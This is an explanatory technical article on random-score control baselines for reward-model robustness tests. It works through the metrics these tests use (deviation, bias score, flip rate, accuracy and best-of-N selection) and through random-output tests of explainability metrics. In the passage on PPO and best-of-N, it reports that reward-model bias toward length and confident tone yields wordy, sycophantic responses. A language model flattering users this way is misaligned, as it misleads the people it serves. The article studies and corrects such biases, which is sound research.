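# Random-Reward Baselines in Tests of Reward-Model Robustness

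## What reward models are and how their robustness is tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns one number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use these scores to choose among responses and to train language models, so scoring mistakes can affect how the finished system behaves. Researchers therefore test reward models for robustness by changing something that should make no difference, such as the wording of an answer, and checking whether the score changes. In a random-reward baseline, they run the same test on a scorer that returns random numbers to learn what result a scorer can get without using the text.

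### How a reward model gets its numbers

One prompt in *reWordBench*, a robustness benchmark (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), is to name two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark." The other is a full sentence listing sharks, whales and dolphins, which is accurate but names three animals instead of two. The benchmark counts the first response as better. A reward model that ranks them the same way might score the first 1.9 and the second 0.5, which are invented but typical numbers.

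Most reward models for chat learn to score responses from human comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the classic method. Contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. The developers then take an existing language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and train the rest to output a single score.

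The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

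For the two ocean responses the gap is 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80, so the model predicts that four in five people would pick the first. Training minimises −log σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The loss is 0.22 if the contractor picked "Dolphin and shark." and 1.62 if the contractor picked the longer sentence. In the second case, the next update moves the two scores closer together.

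The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. A single score is therefore not a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. The InstructGPT developers set the zero point by shifting the scores until responses written by their contractors averaged 0.

Because the two responses in a training comparison share a prompt, the added constant can differ from one prompt to the next without affecting the loss. If a tester rewords a prompt and the response's score drops by 0.3, part of that drop may be a shift in this constant, which the loss does not constrain. Score ranges also differ between models. A change of 0.3 is large for a model whose scores run from 0 to 1 but trivial for one whose scores run from −20 to 20, so anyone comparing two models, or a model with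 random numbers, must first put the scores on a common scale.

Reward models for mathematics often avoid both difficulties because they are trained on correctness labels. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers label each solution 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, then train the model to estimate the probability of a 1. The scores therefore lie between 0 and 1, and each score is meaningful on its own.

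### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Wu and colleagues used N = 64. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 16 responses per prompt and repeated the selection with 113 reward models.

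In the InstructGPT method, the language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits how strongly training optimizes for the score.

This process will tend to amplify whatever the reward model favours by mistake. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave evidence for this by editing a reward model so that its scores depended less on superficial traits such as length and confident tone. They then used it for both best-of-N selection and training. The resulting responses were less wordy and less sycophantic, and an independent judge model rated their quality about the same as before.

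### A robustness experiment, step by step

The tester makes one edit to an input and scores the original and edited versions with the same reward model. The two versions form a perturbation pair. The tester repeats this for hundreds or thousands of inputs, then summarizes the score differences in one or two numbers.

Whether a reward model's score should change depends on the edit. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026), which audits language models that make decisions about people, distinguishes edits that preserve the right answer from edits that change it. Paraphrasing a text preserves the right answer, as does changing the applicant's stated gender in a loan application or college file. Inserting a wrong number into a correct solution changes the right answer, so a reward model should respond to it. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), rephrasing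 lowered a mathematics reward model's score by 0.01 on average, and altering numbers lowered it by 0.85.

The edit is often the weak point of the experiment. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had a language model rewrite texts to flip their sentiment and found that it also tended to fix typos, so a naive comparison measures the combined effect of sentiment and spelling. Swapping names can also change a text's meaning. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, swapped the names of people in online comments on the assumption that the name should not matter, but conceded that comparing someone to Hitler is not the same as comparing him to Gandhi.

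Testers can guard against edits that change which response deserves the higher reward. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, test reward models that watch a robot and score its progress towards a goal stated in words. They paraphrased the goals and discarded a paraphrase if any of three language models flagged a difference in meaning. On a sample of 210 paraphrases, this filter caught 24 of the 25 that human annotators had flagged, but also discarded 17 that the annotators thought were fine. Wu and colleagues instead applied the same edit to both responses in a comparison. Wrapping an answer in quotation marks arguably makes it worse, but doing so to both answers should leave their ranking unchanged.

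### Deviation and bias score

Let $s_i$ be the score of the original in pair $i$ and $s_i'$ the score of the edited version, with $N$ pairs in all. The deviation is the average size of the change, and the bias score is the average change with its sign:

$$\text{deviation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |s_i' - s_i|, \qquad \text{bias score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i' - s_i).$$

Suppose a reward model scores four reference letters, each in a version about a man and an otherwise identical version about a woman.

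| Letter | Score, "he" | Score, "she" | Difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The bias score is 0 and the deviation is 0.30. Men and women get the same average score, but every letter's score moved by at least a fifth of the scale. An auditor who looked only at the bias score would clear this model, although the woman whose letter fell from 0.60 to 0.30 could reasonably complain.

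The absolute value of the bias score is never larger than the deviation. The two are equal only when no two differences have opposite signs, so a deviation of 0.30 with a bias score of −0.30 would mean that the edit raised no letter's score. If the deviation is larger, some increases and decreases are cancelling out in the bias score.

Studies differ in whether they report signed score changes, absolute ones, or both. Reber and colleagues estimate the signed average, which they treat as the causal effect of an attribute on the reward. Xu and colleagues plot absolute differences. *BIAS-ID* (2026), a framework for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports both a signed shift and a sensitivity figure that ignores direction. Prabhakaran and colleagues also report both, though their "score deviation" is a standard deviation across names, not the average absolute difference defined here.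 In the toxicity classifier they tested, replacing a pronoun with a particular name raised the score by a little over 0.03 on average for some names and lowered it by almost 0.02 for others. The gap between the highest and lowest scores that different names produced in the same sentence averaged more than 0.10. Part of this difference arises because a range over many names picks out the extremes, but the signed averages alone would have made the classifier look more stable than it was.

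### Flip rate and accuracy

For best-of-N selection a score may wander freely as long as the order of the responses holds. The flip rate measures exactly that. Take $M$ comparisons, and let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the scores of the two responses before the edit and $a_j'$ and $b_j'$ their scores after it:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[(a_j - b_j)(a_j' - b_j') < 0\big].$$

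The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the comparisons in which the gap changes sign. A paraphrase that changes the ocean scores from 1.9 and 0.5 to 1.1 and 1.3 causes one flip. For a Bradley-Terry model, the flip rate is a safer measure than the deviation when the edit changes the prompt, because a constant added to every score for the same prompt cancels in both gaps.

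Jeung and colleagues use the same name for something slightly different. The models they test score a robot's progress from 1 to 5, and a flip occurs when a paraphrased goal turns a failing score (1 or 2) into a passing one (4 or 5) or the reverse. With the heaviest rewriting, 26% of paraphrases flipped the verdict of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model, compared with 4.5% for a small dedicated reward model. They also counted the robot recordings that received both passing and failing scores across their paraphrases, and found 61% for Gemini and 9% for the dedicated model. The second count has to be higher because each recording has about nine paraphrases and a single contradiction is enough.

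Another related measure is the share of perturbation pairs in which the edited version scores higher, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) call the skew in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. It is 50% in the table of letters. A skew far from 50% is a fault only if the edit should not matter. The preference models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* scored the version formatted as a list higher in 89.5% of cases, but the human judges also tended to prefer lists, and among the reward models, structure was the trait on which model and human choices disagreed least.

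None of these measures requires anyone to know which response is better. Accuracy does. If $x_i^+$ is the response that the benchmark labels as better and $x_i^-$ the other one, Liu and colleagues write it as

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i^+) > r(x_i^-)\big].$$

With more than two responses, the reward model has to give the correct one the highest score. A robustness test computes accuracy before and after the edits and reports the drop. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in the standard way, and its accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 93.6% to 78.3% when they transformed the inputs.

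The drop in accuracy is the share of comparisons that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right. It is related to the flip rate much as the bias score is related to the deviation. If 15 comparisons in a hundred go from right to wrong and 15 others go from wrong to right, accuracy does not change, but the flip rate is 30%. The 15-point drop in the chat comparisons therefore means that at least 15% of them flipped, and the true rate could be higher. Wu and colleagues also found edits that barely affected accuracy but changed the raw scores drastically. Such edits would do little harm to best-of-N selection, but they might harm training that uses the scores directly.

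### Why a test needs a control

Readers cannot tell from the formula whether a deviation of 0.30 is large, or from a bias score of 0 whether the model is fair or merely erratic. Experimenters in other fields handle this kind of question with a control, a condition that leaves out the thing under study and keeps everything else the same. In a drug trial, the recovery rate among patients who take a sugar pill shows how many would have recovered without the drug.

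When a language model rewrites a text to change its sentiment, it can also fix typos, which may change the reward model's score. To control for this, Reber and colleagues had the language model rewrite its own rewrite to restore the original sentiment, then compared the two rewrites. Both had their typos fixed, so the effect of those fixes on the score cancelled out and the effect of sentiment remained.

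A control for the scorer keeps the same pairs, edits and formulas but replaces the reward model with a scorer that has no information about the text. A reward model can match this replacement's result without understanding the text, so its own result is impressive only to the extent that it differs. Ranking benchmarks already include such a control for accuracy. For example, the results table of *RewardBench* (2024) has a row labelled "random", at 50.0.

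Two obvious kinds of reward model give scores that carry no information about the input. A random reward model ignores its input and returns a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It makes a fresh draw every time, so two copies of the same text get unrelated scores, and the changes in score are large but equally likely to be up or down. A constant reward model gives every input the same score, say 0.5, so editing the input never changes it. Wu and colleagues paired their robustness figures with a measure of quality because of cases like this, noting that a perfectly robust model of low quality would be useless.

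## What scores a uniform random reward model receives

A random reward model ignores the text, but it still gets a definite result on every robustness metric, which simple algebra can give when scores are drawn uniformly. If scores range from 0 to 1, an edit changes the model's score by 1/3 on average. Its bias score is close to zero, and it picks the better of two responses half the time.

The random-score figures below are calculations, and published audits offer little to check them against. Where the figures appear beside a study's results, the study did not report them. The "random" row in *RewardBench* covers only accuracy, and no audit of a language reward model appears to report the deviation and bias score of a uniform random scorer. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for grading AI benchmarks, gives full points for reporting random performance only if developers state it for every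 task, because users otherwise cannot tell ability from chance or a quirk of the metric. In climate science, *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) uses a uniform random explanation as the zero point for grading methods that explain the predictions of neural networks trained on climate data.

### The size of a random change

Call the random score of the original $U$ and that of the edited version $V$. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the pair $(U, V)$ is a random point in a square with sides of length 1. The two scores differ by more than some amount $t$ only in two opposite corners of the square. Each corner is a triangle with two sides of length $1-t$, and together they have area $(1-t)^2$. Hence

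$$P(|V-U| > t) = (1-t)^2, \qquad E|V-U| = \int_0^1 (1-t)^2\,dt = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The expected deviation is 0.33, but a quarter of individual changes exceed half the scale and 19% are smaller than 0.1. An auditor who looked at only a handful of pairs would probably find one where the random model seemed stable.

The signed difference $V-U$ has mean 0 because both scores average 0.5. Each score has variance 1/12, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the difference has variance 1/6 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1/6} \approx 0.41$. This is larger than the mean absolute difference of 0.33 because squaring gives extra weight to the largest differences.

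Both figures are fractions of the scale, so the control has to draw from the same range as the model it is compared with. Even then, the comparison can make a trained model look better than it is if its scores cluster in the middle of its range. Dividing the deviation by the standard deviation of the scores mostly removes this problem. The random deviation is 1.15 standard deviations for uniform scores and 1.13 for bell-shaped ones, so the shape of the distribution hardly matters.

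### Why the deviation is large and the bias score is not

Write $d_i = s_i' - s_i$ for the change in pair $i$ and $\bar d$ for the average change, which is the bias score. For any scorer and any set of pairs,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2 = \bar d^{\,2} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (d_i - \bar d)^2.$$

The mean squared difference equals the squared bias score plus the variance of the differences. For a random reward model, the mean squared difference is about 0.167, nearly all of it variance. For a scorer that always adds 0.5 when a letter concerns a woman, it is 0.25, all of it squared bias. The deviation depends on both terms, but the bias score measures only the shift common to all pairs.

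In the earlier table of four reference letters, the mean squared difference was 0.095, the squared bias was 0, and the deviation was 0.30. A random reward model could easily have produced that table, but so could a trained model whose scores change a lot when the pronouns change, in a direction that depends on the rest of the letter.

Trained reward models, like random ones, can have large individual gaps that nearly cancel on average. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, scored two sentences for each of 60 occupations, each in a female and a male version. For the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the average gap per occupation was −1.175 in the model's own units, and the average absolute gap was 26.975. The square of the average gap is therefore less than 0.2% of the mean squared gap. In the same design, a random reward model would have an average absolute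 gap of 0.23 and an average gap of around 0.03 in either direction. Its average absolute gap would be about 8 times the size of its average gap, compared with 23 times for Eurus.

Eurus was not scoring at random, even though its bias score and deviation both look random. Across all 240 female–male pairs, it scored the female version higher about 65% of the time, whereas a random model would fall between 44% and 56% about 95% of the time. The average did not show this preference, presumably because some large gaps in favour of men offset many small ones in favour of women.

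### What sample size does

The expected bias score of a random reward model is 0, but no sample gives exactly 0. With $n$ pairs, the score's standard deviation is $0.41/\sqrt{n}$. Because the score is an average of many independent differences, it closely follows a bell curve, and its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ times its standard deviation.

| Pairs, or items per group | Deviation, 95% range | Bias score, average absolute size | Bias score, 95% range | Largest gap among ten groups, average |
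|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 to 0.38 | 0.033 | ±0.080 | 0.089 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 to 0.35 | 0.010 | ±0.025 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.003 | ±0.008 | 0.009 |

As the sample grows, the deviation converges to a third and the bias score approaches zero. Random numbers routinely produce a bias of 0.03 with 100 pairs, but the same bias with 10,000 pairs would be more than seven standard deviations from zero.

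The last column covers audits that use a different set of texts for each group and score every text separately. The mean of 100 uniform scores has a standard deviation of 0.029. With two groups, the gap between the means averages 0.033. With ten groups, the auditor reports the gap between the highest and lowest means, which averages 0.089 even though the scores don't depend on the group. A threshold meant for one planned comparison is too lenient here, because the auditor picks the two groups after seeing the scores.

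Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a measure of this kind in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. They had eight reward models score 2,000 scientific abstracts from each of eight fields, then divided the largest gap between field averages by the overall average score. Uniform random scores between 0 and 1 would give about 3.7%. The two lowest figures among the eight models were 9.78% and 12.49%, so sampling noise alone does not explain either. But the percentage depends on where zero falls on a model's scale. If the random scores ran from −1 to 1 instead, their overall average would be close to 0, and the same noise could produce a figure in the hundreds of percent. One of the eight models had a negative overall average, which made its figure negative, at −111.52%.

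An auditor can also set such thresholds without a formula by using the data to estimate the null distribution, which is the spread of values that the metric takes when the edit has no systematic effect. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) converts each score gap into the model's confidence that the preferred response is better, and records how far the edit lowers that confidence in each comparison. It then gives each difference a random sign, recomputes the test statistic, and repeats this many times. The drop is significant if the real statistic exceeds nearly all of the recomputed ones. A model fails only if the drop is both significant and larger than a margin that the user chooses.

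For a random reward model, the assumption behind sign-flipping holds exactly, because a rise and a fall of the same size are equally likely. Its average confidence is 0.5 both before and after the edit, so at the 5% level it would show a significant drop in only one test out of twenty. Zang and colleagues tried ten kinds of edit on chat comparisons with 26 reward models, and only four models showed no significant drop on any of them. More often than not, a random reward model would also have shown none. The test detects systematic loss of confidence, as it is meant to, but a random model passes easily because it has no confidence to lose.

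### How often random scores reverse a ranking

Suppose a tester rewords the prompt, and the random reward model draws new scores for both responses. The new ranking is independent of the old one, so it reverses half the time on average, giving an expected flip rate of 1/2.

Many experiments edit only one response and leave its rival alone. If the tester keeps the rival's original score $b$, three draws matter: $b$, the edited response's old score $a$, and its new score $a'$. The ranking reverses exactly when $b$ lies between $a$ and $a'$. Any of the three draws is equally likely to be the middle one, so

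$$P(\text{flip}) = P(b \text{ lies between } a \text{ and } a') = \int_0^1 2b(1-b)\,db = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The integrand shows why 1/3 is lower than 1/2. A rival that scored 0.95 stays ahead after most redraws, whereas a rival at 0.5 loses its place half the time. Both results hold for any continuous distribution of scores, so flip rates need no rescaling when the control and the trained model use different scales.

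*DynaCF* (2026), a method for making reward models depend less on surface features, rewrites the preferred response to neutralise traits such as formatting or wordiness and keeps the prompt and the rejected response fixed. One of its measures is the absolute change in the gap between the two responses' scores. If the rejected response keeps its original score, that score cancels out, and a random reward model would average 1/3. If the program scores the rejected response again and gets a new number, the average rises to 7/15, or 0.47.

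The method also has a flip indicator, which equals 1 whenever the edited response scores below its rival, even if it was already behind before the edit. A random reward model would set the indicator to 1 in half of all comparisons. In a third of all comparisons, the preferred response would be behind both before and after the edit, and in only a sixth would it go from ahead to behind. Two studies that each edit one response could both report a "flip rate" but define a flip differently, so that the random value is 33% in one and 50% in the other.

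Thresholds change the figure again. Jeung and colleagues count only moves between failing scores (1 or 2) and passing ones (4 or 5), and a scorer that picked a whole number from 1 to 5 at random would make such a move for 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 32% of rewordings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 26% under the heaviest rewriting is uncomfortably close. Their count of recordings that received both verdicts needs no reference wording. With nine wordings, a random scorer would give both verdicts to

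$$1 - 2(0.6)^9 + (0.2)^9 \approx 98\%$$

of recordings, against 61% for Gemini. With two wordings, the random figure would be 32% again. A reader who does not know the number of wordings cannot interpret this measure at all.

*The Art of Interrogation* (2026) contains one of the few published derivations of the reward a random guesser would receive. The paper rewards models for giving consistent answers to related questions about space, and it considers three rules for pairing the answers. Two of the rules give the guesser 1/2 regardless of the number of answers. The strictest rule gives about $1/\sqrt{\pi K}$ with $K$ answers per question, which is 0.20 for eight answers and 0.10 for 32. The designers preferred this rule because it does not reward guessing.

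A flip rate can exceed 1/2. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of language models that judge pairs of responses, describes a judge that always favours whichever response is listed first. Its verdicts are repeatable when the order stays the same, but swapping the order makes it pick the other response every time. Its flip rate is therefore 100%, twice what coin-tossing would give.

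### Four ways to program a random reward model

A programmer can implement a model that "returns a random number" in two ways. The program can draw a new number at every call, which is what "random reward model" has meant so far. It can also compute the number from the input with a hash, a fixed scrambling rule whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The result then depends on what the program hashes. This could be the full text of the prompt and response, the response alone, or only the item's label in the dataset, which the original and edited versions share.

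| The score depends on | Deviation, no edit | Deviation, prompt edited | Deviation, response edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh draw per call) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Full text of prompt and response | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Response alone | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Item label | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four versions assign uniform random scores to items, so histograms of their scores would look the same. But the version that uses the item label gets a perfect deviation on every edit, and the version that uses only the response gets one whenever the tester edits only the prompt. In the robot experiment, the goal changes and the recording stays the same, so a program that hashed only the recording would never flip a verdict, even though its scores would be unrelated to the robot's progress.

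The version that hashes the full text is the best match for an ordinary reward model. A trained reward model scores text without any random step, so it gives the same text the same score each time, or very nearly. Language models used as judges often do have a random step. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines a judge as a random process that may return different verdicts for identical input, and measures its consistency by repeating the trial under fixed conditions. The fresh-draw version is the fairer control for such a judge.

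The choice between drawing fresh scores and hashing the text matters most when the experiment includes a run that measures the model's own randomness. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found strong inconsistencies in a language model's forecasts in around 30% of tests that paraphrased the question, but in only 6% of the baseline run, so output randomness could explain only a small part of the inconsistency. A random model that drew fresh scores would be inconsistent at the same rate in both runs, and a tester would correctly attribute this to noise. A random model that hashed the text would show no inconsistency in the baseline and a great deal under paraphrasing. The tester would conclude that it was extremely sensitive to wording, which is true in the sense that its scores depend on the exact text.

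A hash also makes the control give the same result on every run. If it gives women's letters a bias score of 0.06 on 100 pairs by chance, it will give 0.06 again the next time. To estimate the null distribution, the programmer has to add a different string to the input on each run so that the hash produces new numbers.

Asking a language model to make up the scores is no substitute for drawing them at random. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) told language models to choose randomly between social groups, and most still favoured particular groups. Such a control would introduce the preferences that the audit is meant to measure.

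### Random scores beside other artificial scorers

The table compares the random reward model with four simple scorers. A constant scorer gives every response 0.5. A perfect scorer gives 1 to the better response and 0 to the worse one, whichever group the text concerns, and a reversed scorer does the opposite. A group-bonus scorer gives 0.4 to the better response and 0.1 to the worse, but adds 0.5 whenever the text concerns a woman. The edit changes a man to a woman, and accuracy is measured on comparisons of two responses.

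| Scorer | Deviation | Bias score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (fresh draw) | 0.33 | 0, give or take 0.41/√n | 50% |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0% if a tie counts as wrong, 50% if a coin decides |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Group bonus | 0.50 | +0.50 | 100% within a group, 50% between groups |
| Reversed | 0 | 0 | 0% |

On each of the three measures, some other scorer does worse than the random scorer. The group-bonus scorer has a larger deviation and a far larger bias score, and a scorer that gave every woman 1 and every man 0 would reach the maximum of 1 on both. The reversed scorer has the lowest possible accuracy. The random scorer is therefore a baseline for using no information, and a scorer that misuses information can do worse.

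The group-bonus scorer also shows how accuracy can mislead. If both responses in every comparison concern the same group, the bonus cancels and the scorer gets 100%. It errs only when a good response about a man, scored 0.4, is compared with a poor one about a woman, scored 0.6. If the better response is about a man as often as a woman, accuracy in these mixed-group comparisons falls to 50%, which an auditor could easily mistake for random scoring.

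Trained models sometimes fall below chance. Wu and colleagues found that small changes to the input could push leading reward models significantly below random accuracy. In one of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests, which asked models to rank the more pleasant of two situations higher, INF-ORM-70B was right 41.7% of the time. When they reworded the prompt to ask for a pleasant situation, it was right 69.3% of the time. So the model could tell the situations apart quite well, but the original prompt had led it to rank many pairs in the wrong order.

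The constant scorer gives every response the same score, so its accuracy depends entirely on the rule for ties. A random scorer almost never produces ties. *RewardBench* counts a comparison as correct only if the better response scores strictly higher, so a constant scorer would get 0%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez measure group preference by the share of pairs in which version A scores strictly higher than version B, and they count ties for B. A constant reward model would therefore have the strongest possible preference for B by this measure, even though it treats the two versions identically. Real models seldom tie unless they score in whole numbers or round their outputs.

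*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) deals with the constant scorer more directly by averaging two measures: specificity, or treating equally good responses as equal, and discriminative ability, or telling better responses from worse ones. A constant scorer would do perfectly on specificity but fail completely on discriminative ability. By default, the method treats two scores as equivalent if they differ by less than a tenth of the spread in the batch. Random scores would meet that condition in about 19% of pairs, so they would do badly on specificity.

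Changing how a language model scores responses can make it more accurate but less consistent. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, tested DeepSeek-V3.2 in two ways. When the model scored responses one at a time, its accuracy on pairs was 52.5%, barely above chance, and its consistency across paraphrases was 42.3%. When it ranked the whole list at once, accuracy rose to 67.8% and consistency fell to 10.1%. The model's consistency when scoring one at a time did not suggest a random scorer, even though its accuracy did.

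### Choosing the best of n responses at random

If a random reward model draws independent scores for the $n$ responses in best-of-N selection, each response has the same chance, $1/n$, of coming out on top, whatever it contains. Let $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ be the responses and $I$ the number of the winner. For any property $A$ that a response might have, such as being correct,

$$P(Y_I \in A) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\,P(Y_i \in A) = P(Y_1 \in A).$$

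The response with the highest random score has the same distribution as a single response. Generating 64 responses and choosing among them this way takes 64 times as much compute as generating one, without improving the expected quality.

The highest of $n$ uniform draws averages $n/(n+1)$, so the winning score still rises with the number of responses, from 0.50 for one response to 0.94 for 16 and 0.985 for 64. A developer who plotted the average reward of the selected responses against $n$ would see it rise smoothly, although the responses were no better.

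Suppose a language model answers 30% of questions correctly, and a developer selects among four answers to each. A random scorer would pick a correct answer 30% of the time. A perfect scorer would pick one whenever at least one of the four was correct, which is 76% of the time. A reversed scorer, which always picks the worst answer, would pick a correct one only when all four were correct, which is 0.8% of the time.

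The same symmetry gives chance accuracy on benchmarks with a fixed set of responses. When one of four responses is correct, random scores rank it first 25% of the time, the figure that Malik and colleagues give for *RewardBench 2*. The benchmark also includes questions with several correct answers, where part of the mark depends on every correct answer outscoring every wrong one. With three correct answers and three wrong ones, there are 20 equally likely sets of three answers that could rank highest, and only one contains all the correct answers, so chance is 5%.

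Selecting the response with the highest random score performs the same on average as taking a single response only if every response gets its own random score. If the score is a hash of the full text, identical responses get the same score. Suppose a language model answers a question 16 times, writing "Paris", the correct answer, 15 times and "Lyon" once. Independent scores select "Lyon" one time in 16. The hash gives only two scores, one for each distinct answer, so "Lyon" is selected half the time, and this version of the control does worse than taking a single response.

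A constant reward model, or a random one that hashes only the item label, gives all the responses to an item the same score, so the choice depends on how the code breaks ties. Most libraries return the first of several equal maximums. If the responses are in the order the language model wrote them, this is again equivalent to taking one response. If the benchmark file lists the correct response first for every item, a scorer that gives every response 0.5 gets 100%.

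## Random outputs as a test of robustness metrics in explainable AI

Random outputs can also test a robustness metric, because a metric that gives pure noise a good result is flawed. The clearest precedent comes from explainable AI, which tries to show why a model made a particular prediction. An explanation method scores each part of the input, such as each pixel of an image, by how much it drove the prediction. The explanation is robust if slight changes to the input change those scores only slightly.

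Researchers in explainable AI rarely know the right explanation for a model's prediction. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied four popular explanation methods to a neural network's prediction that one patient had diabetes. One method counted the patient's body mass index as evidence for diabetes, and another counted it as evidence against. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that without true explanations, nobody can confirm that a metric used to evaluate explanations measures what it is supposed to. Researchers can still test the metric on artificial cases where they know the result in advance.

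### MAX-Sensitivity and AVG-Sensitivity

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, built two such cases to test two measures of robustness. Both measures start with an image $x$ and make $k$ slightly altered copies $x_1, \dots, x_k$, all within a small distance of the original. The explanation method then explains every copy. If $E(x)$ is the list of numbers that explains $x$, the measures are

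$$\text{MAX} = \max_{j} \lVert E(x_j) - E(x) \rVert, \qquad \text{AVG} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert E(x_j) - E(x) \rVert,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared differences. Suppose an image has two pixels with importances (0.7, 0.2), and three altered copies give (0.7, 0.2), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.3). The distances are 0, 0.5 and 0.1, so MAX-Sensitivity is 0.5 and AVG-Sensitivity is 0.2. Lower is better. If the explanation were a single number, AVG-Sensitivity averaged over many inputs would be the same thing as the deviation of a reward model.

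### The perfect-explanation test and the random-output test

For the perfect-explanation test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used a decision tree because its explanations can be read directly from its structure. A decision tree makes a prediction by following a chain of yes-or-no questions, each about one pixel. Only the pixels in that chain affect the prediction, and the importance of each depends on how well its question sorted the training examples. They trained the tree on 50,000 synthetic images of squares, crosses and circles on textured backgrounds, and used another 2,000 for validation. Its predictions were off by 0.033 on average, for a target between 0 and 1. Since the explanations were exact, the test required a sensitivity of 0.

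The random-output test uses no working model. For each image, the explanation is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the prediction is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reasoned that such a system has no robustness, so they required a sensitivity of 1.

| Test | Required value | MAX-Sensitivity | AVG-Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect explanation | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
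| Random output | 1 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

Both measures passed the first test but failed the second, where their values were almost as low for noise as for perfect explanations. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that the measures are unreliable.

That conclusion depends on the required value of 1, which does not follow from the formulas. MAX-Sensitivity can exceed 1. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* and reported values as high as 1.33 for real explanation methods. If each explanation is fresh Gaussian noise on an image with $d$ pixels, the expected distance between two explanations is about $\sqrt{2d}$, or 141 for 10,000 pixels. If the program drew the noise once per image and reused it for the altered copies, the distance would be exactly 0. Neither value is close to 0.011. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame the restriction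 to nearby samples, but fresh noise differs just as much between two nearly identical images as between two unrelated ones.

A difference in units would account for the reported 0.011. In their climate study, Bommer and colleagues used a version of AVG-Sensitivity that divides each distance by the size of the input, $\lVert x \rVert$. If the code for the random-output test did the same, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 255, the number of pixels would cancel, leaving $\sqrt{2}$ divided by the root-mean-square brightness. A brightness of 129 gives 0.011. This would also explain why the results had a spread of 0.003, over a quarter of their size, because images vary that much in brightness, while the distance between two noise patterns of 10,000 pixels varies by less than 1%. This is a guess, since the paper that reports the random-output test mentions no such division. If it is right,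 both measures responded strongly to the noise, and the value they were expected to reach was wrong.

The same mistake would be easy to make with reward models. Suppose a tester makes $k$ edits to each input and records the largest change in score. For a random reward model, the expected result is

$$\frac{3}{4} - \frac{1}{k+1} + \frac{1}{2(k+1)(k+2)},$$

which is 0.33 for one edit and 0.66 for ten. It never exceeds 0.75, because an original score in the middle of the range can't move by more than half the scale. A tester who required 1 would reject a metric that was working correctly.

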